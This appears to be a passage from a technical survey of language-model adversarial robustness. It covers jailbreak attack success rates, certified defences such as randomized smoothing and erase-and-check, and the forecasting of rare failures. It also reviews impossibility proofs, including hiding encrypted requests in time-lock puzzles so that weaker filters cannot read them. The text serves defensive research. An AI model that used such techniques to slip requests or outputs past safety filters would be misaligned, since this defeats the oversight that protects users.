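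Most of this gap comes from how much the attacker can choose. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token gives the attacker about 16 bits to choose. The activations for one token are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, which is more than 500 times as many. Activation attacks were only about 200 times as effective per token, so they were somewhat less effective per bit, using about 22 bits to control one bit of output, compared with about 8 for token attacks. Fort concludes that tokenization is in some sense a powerful defence, because it leaves the attacker so few choices.

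The experiment is a limited guide to larger systems. The attacker could change the activations by any amount, and the token attack used a simple search that a better method might beat. Forcing an exact sequence is also harder than getting any one of the many answers that a model should refuse to give.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap with images. When they attacked Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output, through text alone, the best method succeeded in 8% of cases. They then attacked MiniGPT-4, which feeds images to Vicuna without changing its weights, and two other systems that accept images. These attacks succeeded every time. The figures are not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the attacks started from random noise instead of a photograph and had no tight limit on how much they could change it. Still, the average ℓ2 change was only between 0.9 and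 3.9. Vicuna's training had not made it robust, and the text attacks were too weak to reveal this.

Newer open models that accept images have the same problem. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), small changes to a photograph of a military tank make a model describe an ambulance. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews research in which neither sharper images nor a larger language model made such systems more robust.

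Some recent systems convert images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but this does not give them the protection that text has, because the attacker still controls the pixels. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues showed in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) that small changes to the pixels can change the resulting tokens. They made the systems considerably more robust by adversarially training only the program that converts images into tokens.

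### From a small budget to any input

Attacks on language models, unlike most attacks on images, have no set limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes defences much harder to compare.

With images, two teams can use the same test pictures, the same budget and the same strong attacks, and compare the robust accuracy of their networks. With language models, some string probably defeats every defence, so a worst-case score would be zero for all of them. Researchers instead report how often particular attacks succeed, and the result depends heavily on the attack. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, the five attacks had these success rates against one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

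| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 2% |
| PAIR | 4% |
| BEAST | 5% |
| GCG | 10% |
| PRS | 97% |

A team that tried only the first four would have judged the model fairly safe.

With text, researchers also lose a useful check on their attacks. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, since he can replace the image with another one. If an attack fails even then, the attack is faulty and the defence may not work. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks on language models already have no limit on their input, yet automated ones still often failed. Researchers therefore can't tell from a failure whether the defence is good or the attack is bad. At the time, people who wrote prompts by hand still did better than the automated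 methods.

An attack's success is also harder to define. A wrong label is easy to count, but people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to classify the answers, and Rando and colleagues warn that an attack may fool that model too. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can also score well simply because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an earlier test on the same system.

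Boreiko and colleagues tried to bring back a measurable limit by counting how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion-token collection of text, and allowing only prompts whose pairs are not too rare. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also recorded how much computation each attack needed. When they adapted the strongest attack to the limit, its average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%. The limit makes attacks comparable, but it measures how ordinary the wording is, not what the prompt means, so a fluent prompt with a harmful purpose passes easily.

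The set of possible inputs is also larger than the set of ordinary messages. A person can put the same request in another language, in an encoding, or in pieces spread over a long conversation. An attacker who can submit tokens directly can also send the same text in several forms, because the same letters can be divided into different tokens. A ten-letter word can be divided in 512 ways, although the vocabulary will not contain all the pieces. Models normally see only one standard division of each text during training, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that training on varied divisions makes them more robust. Long inputs leave more room for attacks, which need not be near the end of the prompt. In a test by Fort, the activations of the first token could still determine about eight output tokens after 2,000 tokens of unrelated text.

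Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view. Defending a language model may be simpler than defending an image classifier, because the language model only has to avoid certain outputs in all circumstances, while the classifier must be able to give every label in the right circumstances. A model can avoid forbidden outputs trivially by refusing every request. The difficulty is to refuse requests for forbidden material and still answer the rest, so any comparison of defences also has to measure how useful the model remains, across tasks that no single test set covers.

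## What can be proved or estimated about failures on text

A certificate rules out every attack within a stated set of inputs, even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it guarantees nothing outside that set. Its value therefore depends on whether attackers stay within the set, and attackers who use text have little reason to do so. If a certificate rules out attacks that replace three words, an attacker can replace four or add a sentence.

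Most certification methods are also conservative, meaning that they sometimes fail to prove an answer stable even when no adversarial example exists. The share of inputs that a system gets right with a certificate is therefore a lower limit on its true robustness, just as the share it still gets right under attack is an upper limit. Exact methods always determine whether an adversarial example exists, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that they had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

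### Replacing words with near-synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, certified programs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed each word up to eight replacements, chosen from its nearest neighbours in embeddings that keep antonyms apart, and dropped those that a language model rated too unlikely in context. The attacker could replace any number of words. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to check one by one.

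Their method, interval bound propagation, covers all the versions at once:

1. For each word, look up the embeddings of all its permitted replacements. For each number in the embedding, record the smallest and largest value.
2. From these ranges, calculate the smallest and largest value that each unit in the first layer could produce.
3. Repeat this for every later layer, using the ranges from the layer before.
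4. If even the least favourable final score gives the right label, the review has a certificate.

Suppose a word has two permitted forms, with embeddings (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), and the score is twice the first number minus three times the second. If each number can vary separately between its two values, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. The score is always positive, so the choice of word cannot change a label that depends on the score's sign. The two words actually score 0.7 and 1.2, but the calculated range is wider because it includes combinations, such as (0.5, 0.2), that belong to neither word. This extra width builds up from layer to layer.

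Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the final range narrow. They compared these with networks trained in two other ways, using 1,000 test reviews. The table gives the results for a convolutional network:

| Training | Correct under a search attack (upper limit) | Correct with a certificate (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
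| To keep the range narrow | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the two limits nearly meet, so its true robustness to these substitutions is known almost exactly. The tradeoff was a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search attack took more than three hours.

The simpler approach of treating a word and its permitted replacements as the same word fails because near-synonyms form chains. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would merge into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

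The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds a single word. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method's ranges also grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too wide to be useful for BERT, which is small by the standards of current language models.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

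Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size, because it uses only the network's answers. Cohen and colleagues developed it for images:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the copies and answer with the most common label.
3. If a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

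As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 this number is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certificate covers changes of up to 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same small distance, so the old and new clouds of copies largely overlap. A network loses the most votes when its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the formula describes that worst case.

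On ImageNet, one smoothed network labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 49% of photographs, its label was both correct and certified against changes of up to 0.5, which is enough to change one pixel value by half its range. For changes of up to 3, the highest certified share was 12%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph and took 110 seconds to compute. It had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a sample.

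Nobody can add a little noise to a word, but a program can hide words at random. Suppose it hides each token with probability β, and an attacker has changed d tokens. With probability β^d, all the changed tokens are hidden, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy now gets the wrong label. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show that an attack can therefore reduce the winning share of votes from p to no less than p − (1 − β^d). If p is 0.99 and the majority decides, this gives:

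| Share of tokens hidden | Tokens still visible in a 100-token prompt | Changed tokens the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 | 0 |
| 80% | about 20 | 3 |
| 90% | about 10 | 6 |
| 95% | about 5 | 13 |

A larger certificate requires the classifier to label the prompt from fewer tokens. In the last row, it would have to detect a harmful request from about five randomly chosen tokens and be right 99% of the time.

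Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to detectors, language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. They replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, and proved this is at least as good. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o kept its answer for an average of 2.02 arbitrary substitutions. When the attacker could change only tokens in a reserved space after the request, a detector built on the smaller Llama 3 model had an average certificate of 6.41 tokens.

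No method that uses only the share of votes on the original prompt can guarantee more than this with the same kind of noise. Larger certificates would need information about the model's internal workings. A certificate also should not be too large. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens are enough to ask the model to refuse a request and explain why it is dangerous. A detector that gave the same answer for every ending of that length would be wrong about some of them.

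*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens instead of hiding them, so its certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. If an attacker inserts r tokens and the program deletes each token with probability ψ, it deletes all the inserted ones with probability ψ^r. The remaining text then has the same distribution as a random deletion from the original text. *AdaptDel* also deletes a larger share of the tokens in long texts, which a program can usually still classify from a smaller share of their words.

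This increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by a factor of up to 10³⁰ compared with earlier methods. But each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions, so for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a factor of 10³⁰ amounts to only about five more edits.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger certificates, averaging 14.6 tokens with 70% of the prompt visible, but its proof does not support them. Let ρ be the probability that no changed token is visible. The proof requires the winning answer to lead the runner-up by more than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. With 70% of the tokens visible and one token changed, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but a lead cannot be more than 1. The method therefore cannot certify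 even one substitution at that setting, because the changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to change the winning answer.

### Erasing parts of a prompt

An attacker wants a harmful prompt to look harmless, and hardly ever the reverse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this asymmetry in a procedure called erase-and-check. Against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a request, it works like this:

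1. A filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program erases the last token and the filter checks what remains. This repeats until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any version, the program rejects the prompt.

One of these versions is always the attacker's original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure must also flag it with any ending of up to d tokens. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, which a developer can measure without running an attack. This rate was 92% on the 520 AdvBench requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 of those requests with DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

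The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to check this many versions:

| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 5 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 491 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 79 million | 7 × 10²⁰ |

If the attacker can add up to d tokens only at the end of a prompt, the program needs d + 1 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try every subset of the prompt that the attacker might have added, and a 100-token prompt has about 75 million subsets of exactly five tokens. In tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens to 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

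More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, because a harmless prompt passes only if every version of it does. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, and these errors were independent, the procedure would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 39% after 491. In practice the errors are not independent, because the versions of a prompt resemble each other. With endings of up to 20 tokens, the procedure still accepted 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. When the added block could be anywhere, accuracy with Llama 2 fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens.

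The certificate fails if the attacker rewords the request, for example by translating it or turning it into a scene in a story. Erasing parts of the new text does not recover the sentence that the filter would have recognized.

### What current certificates cover

The certificates for text cover quite different sets:

| Source | Changes within the set | Result | Example of a change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
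| Jia and colleagues | Any number of listed near-synonyms | 74.2% of film reviews | One inserted word |
| Kumar and colleagues | Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 92% of harmful requests | A reworded request |
| Chen and colleagues | Any substitutions | 2.02 tokens on average | Three or four substitutions in a typical prompt |
| Huang and colleagues | A few insertions, deletions or substitutions | Up to 10³⁰ times as many texts as earlier methods | A full paraphrase |

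None of these proofs covers paraphrase in general. A proof needs an exact statement of what it covers, and nobody has an exact definition of which texts mean the same thing.

All four also certify programs that classify text, not the text that a language model writes. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify written answers using a judge that labels each one safe or unsafe, but they expect useful certificates of this kind to be difficult to obtain. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does certify generated text, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data, not one who changes the prompt. Generated text is harder to certify because changing one token affects all the tokens after it. A different wording may also be harmless, so the paper's method certifies that particular harmful outputs will not appear and lets the rest of the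 text vary.

### Testing without a proof

If a system fails on a share p of prompts, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 3/N, this is about 5%. A system that passes all N tests therefore has a failure rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. After a million, it could be 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers a billion prompts daily.

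The same arithmetic limits randomized smoothing. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, Cohen and colleagues can certify changes only up to about 4σ, because a few in every 100,000 untested copies might still get another label.

The 3/N rule applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If a new group of users is at most k times as likely as the test to produce any given prompt, the failure rate for that group is below about 3k/N. For a group with slightly different habits, k might be 2. But an attacker can send the same failing prompt every time. If the test had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of drawing that prompt, k is 10³⁰ and the bound is useless. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on 20 million random points without finding an error, but a gradient attack on the same network found errors close to typical points.

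Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, which is difficult when a model can write anything. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid this problem by studying models that only score texts, such as those that rank search results. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ends up ranked first, so testers can count successes exactly. The count still depends on how extensively the attacker searches. The researchers ran searches of up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, and found that smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were.

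### Predicting failures too rare to observe

A passed test can also show how close the model came to failing. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so a tester can estimate how likely a prompt was to produce the forbidden answer even when it didn't. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, so testers can predict how high it will be in a much larger set.

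The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the largest probability of a forbidden answer shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻¹² probability of producing the answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁹ probability. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. After three more tenfold steps it is 9 × 0.75³, or about 3.8, so the worst of a million prompts should produce the forbidden answer about once in 6,000 tries. The tester can make this estimate after examining only 1,000 prompts, and may never have seen a failure.

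Jones and colleagues predicted several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasts over such a range are sensitive to small errors in the trend. In the example, the worst prompt fails about 3 times in a million tries if the factor is 0.85 instead of 0.75, and about 3 times in a thousand if it is 0.65.

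A forecast can also miss failures on a kind of prompt that is absent from the sample. If the model always fails on one prompt in 100,000 for a reason unrelated to the trend, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and the trend would not reveal the failure. Like the 3/N rule, the forecast applies to more prompts of the same kind as the sample, not to prompts designed to cause a failure.

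Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in small language models. They specified exactly how to generate random inputs and then estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the rare token, draws them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. If the altered sampling makes such inputs 10 million times as common, and 1% of the draws then produce the token, the true probability is 0.01 divided by 10 million, or one in a billion.
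- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values or output scores, and reads the rare event from the distribution's tail.

Both approaches did better than counting failures in a random sample, and importance sampling did best. But if the altered sampling almost never draws one type of failing input, importance sampling will usually underestimate the probability of failure, with no sign that anything is missing. Extrapolation depends on the shape of a tail that contains no data. Even if that tail follows a bell curve and the rare token needs a score six standard deviations above average, underestimating the standard deviation by 5% makes the estimate about seven times too small.

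Both approaches also need an exact description of where the inputs come from. A developer can write one for random test strings but not for the prompts that attackers will send.

### Failures without an attacker

Language models also fail on questions that nobody designed as attacks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy. The test has 136 groups of four questions, each made up of an original and three close variants with changes such as different names, reordered clauses or a new picture layout. At least three of four people had to answer the original correctly. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

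The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. For 16 correct answers in a row, their average was 86%:

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

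The results are better than independent errors would give because a model's errors tend to repeat on the same question, but they do not spread much to its variants. For the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure, only one question caused it. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three questions together. Passing three versions of a question is therefore only weak evidence about a fourth, and an attacker can keep rewording the question until the model fails.

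Models were more reliable on text than on images. The nine best models got all 16 tries right for 83% to 97% of the text-only groups and 64% to 89% of those with images. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle whose key detail had changed. The models that Ismailov and Asanova tested made a similar mistake: a changed word had reversed a programming problem, but they still solved the original.

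These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. The test is also too small to detect rare failures. It has only 57 text-only groups, so even if a model answered all of them perfectly, we could conclude from the 3/N rule only that it fails on fewer than about 5% of such groups.

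## Impossibility proofs for language models and their filters

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated set can succeed. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to prove instead that every language model trained to refuse harmful requests, or every filter that screens its prompts and answers, has some prompt that defeats it. Such a proof would apply even to defences nobody has built yet. But each published proof needs assumptions about the model, the attacker or the filter, and some of the published conclusions are broader than the mathematics supports.

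### A model with a badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability that the model produces a given text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that its bad and good components would produce it. The weight α is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. Under this decomposition, safety training makes α small but does not remove the bad component.

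A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two suspects. If the bad component is a thousand times as likely as the good one to produce the prompt, the odds in its favour rise a thousandfold, and the model continues the text more as the bad component would. The proof makes two assumptions:

- However long the prompt already is, one more sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average.
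- On a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

An attacker can therefore add sentences typical of the bad component until it dominates. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where log is the natural logarithm.

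Because the length depends only on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour much rarer makes the attack only slightly longer. Suppose log 1/α is 24, so that α is about 1 in 26 billion, and β is 8. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by e⁸, or about 3,000:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of bad to good component | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 26 billion | 0.000000004% |
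| 1 | 1 to 8.9 million | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 1 to 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3,000 to 1 | 99.97% |

For ε = 0.05, the formula gives (24 + 3.0 + 1.4)/8, or about 3.5 sentences. If training made α another thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only 0.9 more sentences.

These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, which were 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. Across those ranges, the formula gives between 1.1 and 6.9 sentences. The estimates are indirect because nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model. In the main test, the researchers trained a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad component. Text written by the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. A protective instruction at the start delayed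 the change by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues summarize the theorem as covering any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing. This is correct within their assumptions, but a positive probability alone is not enough. A model could draw every sentence independently of the text before it and produce a harmful one once in a billion sentences. No prompt would make harm more likely. The proof needs a component that has a fixed weight α and keeps producing harmful sentences. This model has no such component, because the probability of an unbroken run of harmful sentences falls a billionfold with each one added. Real language models do respond to context, so they resemble the mixture more than this example does. But nobody has shown that safety training must leave behind a component that misbehaves after every prompt.

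If α is zero, log 1/α is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, which makes individual harmful answers possible. This doesn't ensure that α is positive, because α is the weight of a component that stays harmful.

The theorem also doesn't cover a separate program that reads the model's answers. Even if a prompt makes the model give only harmful answers, a filter that recognizes every harmful answer can replace each one with a refusal. Wolf and colleagues cover a weaker safeguard, in which the system generates n answers and returns the one with the best score. This adds log n to the bracket in the formula, so in the example above, choosing the best of 1,000 answers lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by 0.9 of a sentence. The safeguard fails because it must return one of the answers, and nearly all of them are bad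 once the prompt is long enough. A filter that can refuse avoids this problem, but it still has to recognize harm.

Limiting the length of prompts would also work in theory. With a limit of two sentences, the bad component in the example would never exceed a weight of 0.03%. But current systems accept prompts as long as books.

### Geometry in the space of answers

The geometric theorems for images guarantee nothing for real documents, which occupy a tiny part of the space of all strings. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) apply a similar argument to the model's answers instead. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as instructions for a dangerous act, and a query, the wording around it, and assume that the attacker can change only the query.

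Suppose that the model has n possible answers for one harmful concept, and h of them are harmful. Its response to a prompt is then a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, or a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A prompt is a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, and the attacker can move the point by up to ε. As on the sphere, the points more than ε away from the harmful zone fill only a small part of the space. The probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

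1 − g · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))), with a = (h − 1 − (n−1)p)/√((n−1)p(1−p)).

As before, Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Training can produce many models, and g is the peak density of their points in the safe region, relative to a uniform distribution over the whole space. The probability in the theorem is therefore over the choice of model, not the choice of prompt.

For example, suppose 101 of 1,001 answers are harmful, and p and ε are both 0.1. Then a is zero, and ε√(n−1) is 3.16. If training produced every possible list of probabilities equally often, g would be 1 and at least 99.92% of the models would have a jailbreak.

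But safety training aims to make some lists far more common than others. Suppose it always produces models whose harmful answers have a total probability of at most 0.1%. Such models fill less than one part in 10¹⁶² of the space, so g exceeds 10¹⁶² and the guarantee disappears. If we measure distance by adding up the changes to all the probabilities, a budget of 0.1 can shift at most 5 percentage points from safe answers to harmful ones. The harmful total would then be at most 5.1%, below the 10% threshold. So none of these models has a jailbreak within the budget, despite the name Su and colleagues give their theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable".

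The proof also assumes that an attacker can move the answer's probabilities by ε towards harm by changing the wording of the prompt. The image theorems need no such assumption, because an attacker who alters pixels can move the input anywhere within the budget. Developers want to know how far new wording can move the probabilities, and they can find out only by experiment.

Su and colleagues identify a plausible cause of jailbreaks. A common training method rewards good answers but penalizes the model for differing from its earlier version, so harmful answers that were possible before training keep some probability. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty so that it compares the model with the earlier version's answers to a safer form of the prompt. This lowered the average success rate of 11 kinds of attack from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9%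 on another.

### Harmful answers that keep a small probability

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the same observation. They call training support-preserving if every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards, however unlikely. They add a filter that can query the model at most q times per prompt, for example by sampling q answers. Their main proposition is that for each q there is a positive harmful rate that no such filter can get below.

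As stated, the proposition cannot be true of every filter. A filter that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt makes no queries and has a harmful rate of zero. The proposition can hold for filters that must return one of the answers they sample, since all q answers may be harmful, but the minimum rate could be tiny. If each of a model's answers had a 42% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt, a filter that always returned the safest of 16 independent answers would give a harmful answer to about one prompt in a million.

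In experiments, the harmful rate was much higher. This table gives the results for a filter that samples several answers and picks the one with the lowest risk according to a list of keywords:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

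These rates were still falling between 16 and 64 answers for all three models, although Dutt and colleagues describe them as levelling off above zero. The same was true of two other filters they tried on each model. The proposition cannot explain the gap between one in a million and 28%. Either the keyword filter often failed to pick a safe answer, or the model gave almost only harmful answers to some prompts. A separate set of keywords decided which answers counted as harmful, with no human check. The experiment shows that simple filters let many answers through, but Dutt and colleagues say that the rates are not lower bounds for all safety mechanisms.

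### Requests that a weaker filter cannot read

Cryptography gives a much stronger argument about filters. A filter usually has far less computing time than the model it protects, because a developer does not want to double the computation for every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference, at least with certain models.

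The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the starting number is 2 and the divisor is 77, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2⁴, which is 16. Real puzzles use divisors hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. The creator chooses the factors and can use the shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

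In outline, the proof hides a request as follows:

1. An ordinary program writes harmless prompts by choosing at random among words that would fit.
2. The attacker's program writes prompts in the same way, except that an encrypted request, together with a puzzle whose solution is the key, replaces the random choices.
3. The model works back from the words to the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
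4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the encrypted choices from random ones. If it blocks the attacker's prompts, it must block harmless prompts about as often.

Unlike the proposition about support-preserving training, this theorem requires the filter to accept nearly all harmless prompts, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Harmless prompts must vary a great deal too, because the attacker can hide a message only where the wording or content is free to vary. With a typical puzzle, the attacker has to hide at least about 4,000 bits. If each word offered two bits of free choice, the prompt would need at least about 2,000 words. A system that accepted only a hundred fixed requests would leave no room for the puzzle.

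The theorem's main limitation is that it proves only that a model built for the purpose behaves this way, not that every model or any commercial one does. An ordinary chatbot does not search the word choices in a prompt for a puzzle, solve it and follow the instructions hidden there. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but point out that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts, which are programs that control digital money. Some had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. A more ordinary form of the same problem arises when a model understands a cipher or a rare language that a small filter does not. Researchers have to measure how often real filters miss such prompts.

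The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These objections concern the expense and purpose of a strong filter, and they don't prove that it would fail. A developer might accept the expense for the riskiest requests.

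Two further theorems cover filters as strong as the model or stronger, but they assume that the model helps the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, anyone can encrypt a request with the model's public key, but only the model has the private key to decrypt it. Either way, the filter lacks the key it would need, and extra computing time does not help it. A company that trains its own model would be exposed to these attacks only if somebody had planted such a key or training had somehow produced one.

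A filter that reads answers avoids the first theorem, because the model has to write its answer in a form the user can read. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer. Their theorem about output filters therefore concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. In the formal version, an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. The puzzle takes so long to solve that no efficient filter can do it, even with more time than the model. But a reader who does not know the puzzle's secret factors could not solve it in practice either, so the theorem does not cover answers that give a user plain instructions for something dangerous.

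Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's inner workings cannot ensure safety on their own. The theorems imply this for an untrusted model that might contain a hidden decoder, but they don't establish how well an outside filter can work for a model without one.

### Rewriting prompts continuously

A defence can also rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no rewriting rule can have all of these properties:

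- It is continuous, so that small changes to the prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten prompt.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every rewritten prompt safe.

The proof assumes that a continuous score f measures how unsafe the model's response to each prompt is, and that a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. It also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it does not fall into separate pieces.

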